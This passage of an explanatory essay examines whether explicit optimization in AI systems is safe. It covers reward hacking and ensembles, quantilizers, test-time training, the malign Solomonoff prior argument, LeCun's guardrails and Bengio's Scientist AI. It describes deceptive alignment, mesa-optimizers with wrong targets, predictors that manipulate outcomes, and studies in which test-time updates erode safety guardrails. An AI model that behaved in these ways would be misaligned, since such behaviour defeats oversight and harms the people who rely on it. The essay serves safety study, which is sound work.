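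The same correction could also hide a better answer. If a third region had excellent answers with a correct energy of −1 but no training data, raising its energy by 3 would rule it out too. Trabucco and colleagues note that too much conservatism stops the solver from leaving the data at all. The superconductor results may show a milder form of this, since the conservative model's best design was worse than the one plain gradient ascent found. Across seven tasks, though, the conservative model's average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for the better of two ensembles.

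A proof for the conservative method shows that, under several assumptions and with a strong enough correction, the network doesn't on average overrate the designs the solver finds. It can still overrate individual designs. The solver also has to take no more than 50 steps, the number used to find overrated designs in training. Energies trained through the solver similarly depend on the number of steps used in training.

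One safeguard is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only if all of them agree. If five networks each had a spurious region of volume 0.001 in an independent random place, a random answer would fall in all five regions with a probability of about 10^−15. But networks trained on the same data can have spurious regions in the same places. On the Ant task, using the lowest of five predictions raised the result from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the best design in the data. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles of reward models in 2023 and concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

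### Limits on how far and how hard to search

Another approach keeps the solver near the data or the original system. This removes many spurious answers but rules out improvements, since, as Trabucco and colleagues point out, the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping and gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this result could depend on their settings. They also note that a small but well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

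*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimization. It proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable outcomes, but that amount would be hard to find in practice.

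One way to limit optimization is to use a satisficer, which accepts the first answer that meets a threshold. In the two-region example, a satisficer that draws answers at random and accepts any with an energy of 0 or below picks a sound answer 99.9% of the time. If the threshold is lowered to −1, it always picks a spurious one.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for this, in which an action with base probability P(x) is chosen with probability at most P(x)/q. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% can therefore make any action at most 10 times as likely as it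 was in the base distribution, and can increase the expected harm at most tenfold, however wrong the scores are.

With random draws as the base distribution, the quantilizer picks a spurious answer 1% of the time when q = 0.1, 10% when q = 0.01, and almost always when q = 0.001. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. A random choice is probably safe, but a hard search for an extreme apple might find only bad ones.

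When the scores are right, a quantilizer performs worse than simply choosing the highest-scoring option. If true quality follows a standard Gaussian and the scores are perfect, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1.75, while the best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this kind of loss will be too large for limited optimization to be worthwhile, because limiting optimization restricts all of a system's planning, including the safe parts.

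The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. A 1% chance of a bad answer becomes a 63% chance of at least one after 100 independent choices. Someone must also choose q, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a related agent could set its own threshold as it learns. The largest gap is the need for a trusted base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. The bound depends on how often that distribution produces harmful actions. If 5% of the base actions are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose a harmful one up to half the time.

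## What if the thing being optimized at test time is a set of weights or a program?

Most candidates in the earlier examples were finished answers, such as a diagnosis, an image or a robot's body. A set of network weights or a program, by contrast, processes further inputs after the solver picks it, so any fault in it can affect all of them.

In the hormone example, the solver adjusts the mean and variance of a Gaussian, so even a bad result is still a Gaussian and can't contain a planner. If the solver adjusts network weights instead, the result could contain one. Ordinary training is explicit optimization too, since people choose the loss and the solver and can read both. That process produced the plans inside the Sokoban networks, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it produces mesa-optimizers. Running the same process at test time with a written-down loss doesn't make it safer.

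### A layer that trains a small model as it reads

A language model has to keep track of what it has read. Standard attention stores something about every earlier token, while a recurrent layer compresses the text into a state of fixed size. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, used the weights W of a small model f as that state. For each token x, their layer does the following:

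1. Multiply x by three matrices to get a key θ_K x, a value θ_V x and a query θ_Q x.
2. Measure how badly f predicts the value from the key, using ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖².
3. Take a gradient step, W ← W − η∇ℓ.
4. Output f(θ_Q x; W), using the new weights.

These steps are the inner loop, which runs during both training and use. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole network to predict the next token. It adjusts the three matrices along with the network's other parameters and stops before anyone uses the model.

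Suppose each token is a pair of numbers, a key and then a value, and f multiplies the key by a single weight W. W starts at 0, and η = 0.1. The loss on the token (1, 2) has a slope of −4, so W rises to 0.4. The loss on the next token, (2, 4), has a slope of −12.8, so W rises to 1.68, closer to the weight of 2 that maps each key to its value.

If the outer loop had swapped the key and value matrices, the same loss on the same tokens would be lowest at W = 0.5. If it had made the two matrices equal, the loss would be lowest at W = 1 for any text, so the layer would learn nothing from the text. The loss formula alone therefore doesn't determine what the inner loop learns.

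| Part of the inner loop | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Squared error, gradient step, shape of f | People wrote it |
| Keys, values and queries | The outer loop learned the matrices |
| Starting weights | The outer loop learned them |
| Step size | People set a base value; the outer loop learned how to scale it for each token |
| Data | The input text, as earlier layers represent it |

Sun and colleagues made the task learnable to avoid designing one by hand. The inner objective therefore has no meaning apart from its usefulness for predicting text, but *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this kind of loss is relevant to predicting the next token.

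The layers do work well. With 125 million weights, a version equivalent to an older design called linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23, and the final linear version reached 11.09. The largest single gain, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from taking a fresh gradient step every 16 tokens instead of computing every gradient at the starting weights. In tests with up to 32,000 tokens of context, the new layers kept improving as the context grew, while Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000.

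The equivalence with linear attention is exact. If f is linear, W starts at zero, η is ½ and every gradient is computed at the start, then each token's gradient is −2(θ_V x)(θ_K x)ᵀ. The steps add up to W = Σ (θ_V x_s)(θ_K x_s)ᵀ, and the output is

Σ θ_V x_s (θ_K x_s · θ_Q x),

which is linear attention. The one-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues had learned essentially this calculation from data. Sun and colleagues also proved that ordinary softmax attention fits their framework if the inner learner stores its examples instead of fitting weights. The phrase "test-time training" therefore covers a lot of familiar machinery and says little about risk.

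How much f can compute matters more. A linear f turns a query into an output with one matrix multiplication, which is too little computation for a search. Sun and colleagues also tested a two-layer network as f, and they suggest much larger ones for video and robots. They add that f could itself be an attention layer, which would nest a second inner loop inside the first.

### Solving the inner problem exactly

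von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced the gradient steps with an exact solution. Their layer finds the matrix Φ that best predicts all the values so far from their keys, with a penalty on large entries and, where useful, less weight on older tokens. The objective is quadratic with a single minimum, so there is a formula for the answer:

output = G(H + Λ)⁻¹q.

Here q is the query, G is the sum of each value times its key, H is the sum of each key times itself, and Λ sets the penalty.

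For the key-value pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a penalty of 0.5 and a query of 3, G = 10 and H = 5, so the output is 10/5.5 × 3, or about 5.5. For the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), with the same penalty and query, the output is about 5.9. The rule y = 2x would give 6 in both cases. The single gradient step described earlier overshot to 24 on the second set of pairs, and solving exactly avoids that overshoot.

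The layer computes the answer with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method for linear equations. With 30 steps, models of up to 1 billion weights had lower perplexity than other recurrent designs and about matched a transformer on average. Stopping each problem once its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about 9 steps with no loss in performance. The models were still worse than the transformer at recalling details from their context, with 41.8% accuracy compared with 52.3%.

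MesaNet would do well on most of the convergence checks described earlier, because a correct solver reaches the same Φ from any start. But the outer loop still determines what counts as a key and a value. Von Oswald and colleagues write that training on text discovers the test-time objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". They connect this to mesa-optimization, although here people wrote the search procedure. The learned objectives also differ within one model. In almost every layer, the problems solved by one or two attention heads became harder as the text grew longer, while those solved by the other heads stayed easy.

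Each solution is only a matrix, so no single Φ can plan, though a network that stacks many of these layers could, as any deep network could.

### Next-token prediction as the inner objective

The inner objective is easier to interpret in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted each one, takes a gradient step on that error, and repeats this with the next batch. A low inner loss means that the model predicted the text well.

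Older methods of this kind trained a network normally and then updated it at test time. In training, they minimized the average of ℓ_t(W_0), where W_0 is the starting weights and ℓ_t is the error on token t. Tandon and colleagues instead minimize the average of ℓ_t(W_{t−1}), the error after the updates made so far (in the simple case of one update per token). This is training through the solver, except that the solver optimizes network weights instead of an answer. In a small test, their method did almost as well as full attention, while the older method barely improved on a network with no memory.

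In models with 760 million weights, test-time training with the key-value loss lowered the error from 2.827 to 2.819, and replacing that loss with next-token prediction lowered it further to 2.806. The gain from changing the objective is small in absolute terms, but it is more than half of the total improvement.

The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But its exact recall was much worse. It retrieved a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. An objective that averages over all the text rewards learning its general character, and a detail that matters to the user may contribute almost nothing to that average.

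These updates are unlikely to create a planner from scratch within one document. A context of 128,000 tokens allows only about 128 gradient steps, on less than a millionth of the text used in training, and the steps change only part of the last quarter of the network. These limits are less reassuring about abilities the network already had, because the outer loop selects starting weights from which a few steps accomplish a lot. Finn and Levine also showed that even one step can in principle carry out almost any learning procedure.

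The model also takes a gradient step on each full batch of tokens it generates, which makes similar text more likely later. Its output can therefore influence its future weights even though the objective stays fixed. This follows from the update rule and is not an experimental finding.

Later work has tried other ways to make the inner loop learn something useful. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains the fast weights (those that change at test time) to predict the network's internal vector for the next token. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps the inner update unchanged and adds questions during post-training, so the slow weights learn to build a more useful memory. In both cases, the target or the update still depends on learned weights.

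### Training on a single hard problem

The methods so far compress text, while *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses test-time training to solve one difficult problem at a time. A language model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights before the next attempt. The score is one divided by the running time for writing fast code, and one divided by the error for removing noise from biological data. The paper reports new best results on almost every problem tested, using an open model.

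This score is easier to interpret than any key-value loss because people wrote it and know what it measures. But the search is over the weights of a full language model, and reinforcement learning on a written reward is the standard setting in which people worry about mesa-optimization. The maze agent learned to seek red even though its reward was also clear.

The task's score may also be too narrow to guide the search alone. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal to the reward and tests this on models with 8 to 235 billion weights. On two mathematical problems, its programs were more varied throughout training than those produced with the reward alone. Adding such a signal broadens the search, but the update then no longer optimizes only the task's score.

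The winning program might itself contain an optimizer. For example, a program for packing circles into a square could sensibly search for good positions. People can read that program and see what it searches for, which they can't easily do with the weights of the model that wrote it.

### Safety after the weights change

Developers normally test a model and then release it with fixed weights. If the weights change during use, the test results may no longer apply to the model.

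In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), training on the user's prompt alone, with no harmful data, raised the average success rate of attacks from 4% to 17%, counting up to ten attempts per request. The updates used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) deliberately trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model to behave well until it received a gradient update on harmless data, after which its safety scores fell sharply. The effect also appeared with step sizes and data not used in that training, and it lasted through hundreds of further updates. Testing only the model's answers before an update can't rule out a fault like this.

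Both results show that an update on harmless data can change behavior that people had checked. This is a more immediate problem than a new planner, which neither result involves.

Some designs limit how long changes to the weights last. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the fast weights return to their learned starting values before each new text. This stops changes from building up across texts but not within a long one.

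### Bayesian inference over every program

A computer program is the most general thing a solver could look for. The Solomonoff prior gives every program a probability that halves with each additional bit of length, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. Bayesian inference then discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

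If the data come from a program K bits long and the predictor always chooses the more probable outcome, it makes at most K mistakes in total. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, but the true program always keeps its initial share of 2^−K, and more than K mistakes would leave less than that. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives the general form, in which the number of errors is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest correct program.

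The bound counts mistakes without considering how much each one matters. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that intelligent agents inside some of the programs could exploit this. Mark Xu developed the argument in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has roughly five steps:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, because the laws of physics can be simple.
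2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of those universes and care about what happens elsewhere.
3. They work out that people in other universes use this prior to make important decisions.
4. They take control of whatever part of their universe counts as the program's output, and make it match the data those people have seen.
5. After many correct predictions, they make a false one when it benefits them.

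The prior contains every program, so it already includes these agents. The question is whether they would receive more probability than a straightforward account of the data. That account needs enough bits to specify the physics of our universe and where in it the data come from. The agents can write their output somewhere that takes few bits to specify, but they have to choose which of many data sequences to imitate. The lengths in the table are made up.

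| What the program must specify | Straightforward account | Account containing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the data | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| Which sequence the agents imitate | 0 bits | 80 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 400 bits |

With these numbers, the agents' account is 2^100 times as probable, and more data doesn't change that ratio until the agents start to cheat. If choosing the sequence took 200 bits, the straightforward account would be about a million times as probable. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that the agents could sample civilizations, find where each one applies this kind of prediction, and favor those whose decisions they most want to influence. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many bits this would take.

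### Where the argument could fail

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that agents inside a program therefore can't use it or simulate anyone who does, which makes step 3 doubtful. The agents would have to understand the prior well enough to influence it without being able to run it. A reply to nostalgebraist argues that such gaps between understanding and running are common, since algorithms for the same problem often vary enormously in efficiency. That seems right in general, but it doesn't show that there is a gap in this case.

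Step 4 may also add more overhead than it saves. If people often need to predict some sequence, there is probably a simple reason why the sequence matters, and that reason may suggest a way to compute it directly. A program that computes it directly avoids the overhead of evolving a civilization that must first decide to help.

Program length also depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. Changing machines alters every length by at most a constant, but a constant of 150 bits would be enough to reverse the result in the table. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. A few disastrous predictions could still occur along the way. Xu also suggests that the agents would look for users whose version of the prior gives the agents' own universe a short description.

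In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth says the argument has partly persuaded him, though he still has many reservations. He noticed that the prior ignores the fact that any predictor is part of the universe it predicts, and he thinks this mistake could make manipulation possible. Someone who replied to Wyeth expects the argument to break down when anyone tries to formalize it, and adds that a real system could only approximate this kind of inference, so the argument might not apply to it.

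The debate has taken place mostly in online posts, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list edited by abramdemski, includes several of them. The argument is a reason to be cautious about exact inference over all programs, but it's weak evidence about any system that people could build.

### Speed limits and smaller hypothesis spaces

One response is to penalize programs that take a long time to run. Suppose we divide a program's probability by its number of steps, and simulating a universe takes 2^200 steps. This adds 200 bits to the total for each account in the table, bringing them to 700 and 600. A 550-bit program that predicts the data in 2^30 steps, about a billion, has a total of 580 and beats them both.

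This removes the simulated civilizations but may not remove the agents. A fast program that predicts the world well might do so by reasoning scientifically, and a compact reasoner could have goals of its own. Such a reasoner would also be much more like something ordinary training could produce.

Restricting what a hypothesis can express gives a firmer guarantee. A causal model over ten named medical variables might specify which variables influence which, with a simple formula for each influence. There are about 4 × 10^18 ways to draw the arrows without creating a loop, roughly the number of 62-bit strings. None of these models contains a civilization, so the number of hypotheses in a space is a poor guide to its danger. The drawback is that the truth may lie outside the restricted space. Proposals such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would generate and weigh theories about the world,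 must balance that risk against the firmer guarantee.

### Ranking the search spaces

The table orders the spaces by how much behavior a single solution can contain, starting with the least.

| What the solver searches over | Worst thing a solution could be | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a fixed distribution | A wrong or overconfident estimate | Follows from the definition |
| Latent vectors that a trained decoder reads | A trigger for the worst output the decoder can already produce | Follows from the decoder being fixed; what the decoder can do is an empirical question |
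| Structured causal models | A misleading explanation, or a hidden circuit if the model has many unlabeled variables | Provable |
| Network weights | A planner with the wrong target | Experiments found planning after ordinary training and weaker safeguards after test-time training; a planner created at test time is an extrapolation |
| Arbitrary programs | An agent that predicts well in order to gain influence | Argument only |

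The row for network weights covers a wide range. MesaNet's matrices belong near the top of the table because they can only apply a linear map, while a language model updated by reinforcement learning at test time belongs near the bottom.

A solution's position in the table also depends on the system that interprets it. If Kong and colleagues' decoder had learned to plan, a latent vector might supply the goal for its planning. If a decoder could run any program encoded in its input, searching over vectors would amount to searching over programs, and the second row would belong at the bottom.

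## Is explicit optimization safe by construction?

One can test whether a design is safe by construction by imagining the worst weights it allows and checking whether the promised safety property still holds. A limit of ten solver steps still holds, because the network can't change the code that counts the steps. If the objective is learned, harmless answers usually can't be guaranteed this way, because the worst weights would give the best score to a harmful answer.

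Researchers have looked for a safety advantage in a written solver, written guardrails, the absence of search at test time, and a training target with only one right answer.

### Writing the solver so that training need not produce one

Hubinger and colleagues suggest "hard-coded optimization", in which people write the search and the network supplies only the objective. They argue that if a design already includes a strong search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, a learned search adds less, so training is less likely to produce one. They claim only that hard-coding "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

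Their toy model helps to show when this would work. In that model, tuning contributes (P − f(x))/N bits of optimization to each situation and learned search contributes x bits. Suppose that a written search contributes another h bits, so the total is

(P − f(x))/N + x + h.

Since h is a constant, it doesn't affect which x gives the highest total. With the earlier made-up values of P = 1000, f(x) = x² and N = 40, training favors 20 bits of learned search no matter how strong the written search is.

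The result changes if the task has a ceiling. Suppose performance stops improving at 35 bits, the most this network can reach unaided.

| Written search (bits) | Bits still needed from the network | Least learned search that supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 |

Explicit search can remove the incentive to learn internal optimization on a task that the search nearly solves, but not on a task where a stronger player always wins more.

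Chess is closer to the second kind of task. Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though it normally runs inside a hand-coded tree search, so hand-coding a search is not enough to prevent a network from learning one. The tree search also supplied the network's training target, so training rewarded the network for imitating a search. This doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues, who claim only that hand-coding a search weakens the incentive to learn one. A proper test of that claim would train the same network with and without a surrounding search and compare how much look-ahead each version learns.

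Hubinger and colleagues see a second advantage in hard-coding, because people can train a network directly to predict reward and then give its predictions to a hand-coded planner. If the system is instead trained only on its behavior, a mistake that happens to produce good behavior can earn a good score. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's internal objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and its world model wrongly predicts that dirt vanishes when the robot removes it. The robot cleans well until its world model improves. Training on predictions would penalize the mistake from the start, even while the robot was cleaning well.

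Training through the solver gives up the second advantage, an objective trained for its own accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the energy had its minimum at 4 although the right answer was 3, and two solver steps happened to end at 3. Because the solver's output was correct, training did not correct the misplaced minimum. Energy-Based Transformers are trained this way, so they have a solver written by people but lack an objective trained for accuracy.

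Hubinger and colleagues concede that, even with direct training, a learned model of reward "will still be underdetermined off-distribution". In the earlier maze with red doors, a reward predictor might respond to redness, and a written planner would then pursue red objects as efficiently as a learned one. A separate reward predictor does improve the chance of catching the fault. An engineer who thinks to test a blue door can compare its score with a red ball's before the robot moves. If the same target were inside a policy network, nobody would know which numbers to read.

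David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, calls this benefit "transparency via architecture". He lists hard-coding the search among the few known ways to address deceptive alignment, in which a trained system behaves as intended only because this serves some other target. He reasons that if search at test time makes systems more capable, engineers should want to build it in deliberately, and that people can understand and control an engineered search better than one that training finds. But the engineered search must not reduce performance, or training will again favor learning another one. Dalrymple sees hard-coding as one component among several and grants that it doesn't rule out learned optimization.

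The worst-weights test supports his view, because the energy function can contain any network, along with whatever computation that network performs. Hard-coding the outer search guarantees what that search does, but it does not limit search inside the objective.

### Guardrails over a learned world model

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes that engineers also write part of the objective. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and later talks on "objective-driven AI", a solver uses a learned world model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs describe the task, and others are guardrails that engineers write and training can't alter. LeCun contrasts this with language models, whose training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. In his design, the solver has to calculate the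 cost of any action it plans.

However, the solver scores predicted states of the world. Suppose a household robot is carrying hot soup near a child, and a guardrail rejects every plan with a predicted collision chance above 0.1%, a threshold invented for this example.

| Plan | Time | Predicted chance of collision | True chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the table | 10 seconds | 0.01% | 5% |
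| Around the room | 14 seconds | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Both plans pass the guardrail, and the solver picks the faster one, which is far more dangerous. The guardrail's code works as its engineers intended. If the world model had the worst possible weights, it would predict no collisions, so the guardrail would never reject a plan.

A harder search makes errors in the world model more likely to matter. If a planner compares thousands of plans, the quick ones that pass the guardrail will include those whose danger the world model failed to predict, for the same reason that a strong search finds designs that a network scores too highly. LeCun's work on LeJEPA doesn't remove this problem, because its planning result assumes the planner already has the true effects of each action.

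Safety also depends on whether a guardrail is a strict limit or one cost among several. Suppose each second adds 1 point to a plan's cost and a guaranteed collision adds 1,000. A predicted collision chance of 0.3% then adds 3 points, so the planner would accept that risk to save 4 seconds. LeCun's 2022 design adds its hard-wired costs together, using weights that a separate module, the configurator, sets to suit the current task. The configurator can therefore change how much a guardrail influences the plan, even if the guardrail itself is immutable.

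Planning also stops at some horizon, beyond which the design relies on a critic, a network trained to predict future hard-wired costs. Suppose the robot plans ten seconds ahead and leaves a knife on a low shelf. A child might not find the knife for an hour, so only the critic's score can count against that plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the design leaves the alignment problem unsolved. In his view, nobody knows how to write costs that capture something like concern for people, and the critic might learn the wrong lesson even from good costs.

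LeCun's paper also proposes training a fast reactive policy to copy the planner's actions, so that the system doesn't have to plan familiar tasks every time. This is amortized optimization. The guardrails influence what the policy learns, but the system doesn't evaluate them when the policy acts unless engineers add a separate check.

Guardrails that limit something the system sets directly do pass the worst-weights test. If software caps a motor's force at 20 newtons before each command reaches the motor, no error in the world model can raise the force above 20. This guarantee needs only correct code and working hardware. But it is narrow, since 20 newtons is enough to tip a pan of boiling water. "Never injure anyone" would be a much more useful guardrail, but to apply it a robot has to recognize people and predict what will happen to them, and both abilities are learned.

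LeCun has compared designing guardrails to making jet engines reliable, which took decades of refinement. That approach seems sensible for household robots, where engineers can learn from small failures. But the comparison supports careful testing, whereas a system that is safe by construction wouldn't depend on testing to show that it is safe.

### Is search itself the risk?

Beren Millidge reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. He considers direct optimization riskier than amortized optimization because more computation can carry a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its past behavior. An amortized system gets its behavior from its training data, so a faster processor just produces the same answer sooner.

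Suppose that one in 10,000 of a language model's answers contains a flaw that wrongly raises its learned score above that of any sound answer. Developers test the system on 500 problems, generating 10 answers to each and keeping the one with the highest score. A flawed answer wins on about 0.1% of problems, so there is a 61% chance that the developers see none in the whole test. A customer then uses the same weights and objective but generates 10,000 answers per problem, and a flawed answer wins 63% of the time. If the system had generated only one answer per problem, the rate would have been one in 10,000 for both the developers and the customer.

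This is a good argument for retesting an explicit optimizer whenever someone gives it more computation. It is a weaker argument for trusting amortized systems, because it assumes that a system designed to be amortized is also amortized internally. The Sokoban networks are the clearest counterexample, since they plan and benefit from extra steps even though nobody programmed a search into them. Someone who judged them by their design would expect extra computation to make no difference. In an explicit system, people can at least count the steps and candidates.

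Staying near the training data is also less reassuring if an optimizer produced the data, as it did for Leela. Likewise, after reinforcement learning against a reward model, a language model can produce answers in a single pass that the reward model scores too highly. An amortized system can therefore stay close to behavior that a hard search found earlier.

An amortized system may produce outputs far from its training data when given unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network learns drug doses from patients who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and receive 5 to 10 milligrams. If it has learned to multiply weight by 0.1 and someone types 7,000 instead of 70, it recommends 700 milligrams, which is 70 times the highest dose in the data, without doing any search.

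If a one-pass network has the worst possible weights, the only guarantee left is a limit on its computation. A network with 15 layers can take at most 15 steps, although it can do a great deal in them. The limit disappears if the network's outputs become its later inputs, as they do when a language model reasons in text.

More computation isn't always dangerous. A maximizer finds more extreme answers the longer it searches, whereas a correct calculation of a posterior converges to a fixed distribution. Yoshua Bengio's proposal relies on this difference.

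### A target with one right answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio calls it the Scientist AI, and LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing it. He told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into an AI system would also make it safe.

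The design has two parts. A theory generator proposes causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Bayes' rule sets each theory's weight in the average, using a prior that favors short theories, as the Solomonoff prior does.

Averaging matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose two theories fit the data about a drug equally well. According to one, the drug harms nobody, and according to the other, it harms 40% of patients. The average risk is 20%, so a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would block the drug. Ordinary training does not reward a network for accounting for both theories. The network can fit the data just as well by learning only the first, and it would then predict no harm.

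Calculating the average exactly would mean going through every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate it. Some of its training data would come from simulations that use the theory generator's output. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page although playing well takes a large network. They considered MCMC but prefer a network because MCMC can be slow and inaccurate, especially when the probable answers lie in separate regions. The Scientist AI is therefore mainly an amortized system at test time, and the argument for its safety depends on its training objective. It can also use extra computation to generate explanations before it answers a question.

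The central claim is that the training objective has a single optimum, the correct set of conditional probabilities. If many sets of answers had equally low loss, training would have to settle on one of them for some other reason, and that one might serve a hidden goal. More computation brings the network closer to the unique optimum, so the 2025 paper claims hard safety guarantees "asymptotically", meaning in the limit of unlimited computation.

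Only one set of answers minimizes the loss, but different weights can produce it, so a network that reaches the optimum may or may not contain a search. At the exact optimum this wouldn't matter, because a hidden goal couldn't change any answer without raising the loss. In a network that falls short of the optimum, a hidden goal could change answers without raising the loss.

Even a unique target can be a bad one. The theories in the latest version of the design may include computer code of any length, and the malign prior argument concerns this kind of hypothesis space. If a manipulative program dominated the posterior, a perfectly trained network would repeat its predictions. LawZero's researchers assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and they do not analyze the case where someone engineered either one to steer the outcome.

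### Training that ignores the effects of answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far. In this version, a Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. An Explainer suggests other statements that might bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. In *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the two parts as an estimator and a generator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it evaluates whatever the generator proposes.

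The training data need preparation first, because people write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a network that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that claims its product is safe. The training data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor would assess separately whether the product is safe. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states what this preparation must achieve but doesn't yet provide an algorithm for it.

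The other requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Rewarding accuracy alone is not safe. For example, a system might publish the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it publishes 99%, depositors panic and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are right, but the second outcome is easier to predict, so its average penalty under the standard logarithmic score is 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the first. If developers kept whichever version of the system scored best after deployment, they would unintentionally select the one that causes bank failures.

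Consequence-invariant training forbids that selection by requiring the training objective, the updates and the choice between versions to depend only on a fixed dataset. The Predictor still learns to estimate how likely a failure would be if the published forecast were 10%, 99% or any other number. Separate code, called the scaffold, then decides which forecast to publish, using rules that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the least predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these estimates accurate is still an open problem.

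Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Take any relabeling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabeling and every question, where Q(y | x) is its probability for y given x.

In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. The world is symmetric between left and right. If b(z) is the predicted chance of a step to the right from position z, minus one half, then invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z). A predictor trying to steer the marker to +5 would have to push right from both 3 and −3, which breaks this rule. Steering toward 0 satisfies it, because that means pushing left from 3 and right from −3. Invariance therefore blocks a preference between futures that the prior treats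 as interchangeable, but not every preference.

They require the training process to have this symmetry, but not the trained Predictor, whose errors will almost always be lopsided in some way. They call the requirement strong and hard to verify from behavior.

Removing the reward for influencing the world improves on training on outcomes, because it takes away a predictor's most direct reason to learn manipulation. But training still rewards internal search when search makes predictions more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something like human judgment inside the network, "complete with internal motives", and that a network could reuse the same machinery to optimize for an objective of its own. The Scientist AI has to predict people and other AI systems very well, so this risk is greater for it than for a network that predicts the weather.

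### What finite computation does to the guarantee

No real network will reach the exact optimum, and a low average loss doesn't show where the remaining errors are. Suppose the correct answer to each of a million questions is 50%. One predictor is off by 1.2 percentage points on all of them. Another is perfect except on 100 questions about safety, where it reports a 0.1% risk instead of 50%. Both have an average loss of about 0.0003 nats, measured by KL divergence. The first would be an excellent guardrail, but the second would approve 100 actions that each have a 50% chance of causing harm.

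The 2026 design therefore requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions. If 1,000 such questions together receive 10% of the total weight, the second predictor's loss rises a hundredfold, to about 0.03. That makes the fault much easier to notice, provided the designers recognized which questions were relevant to safety.

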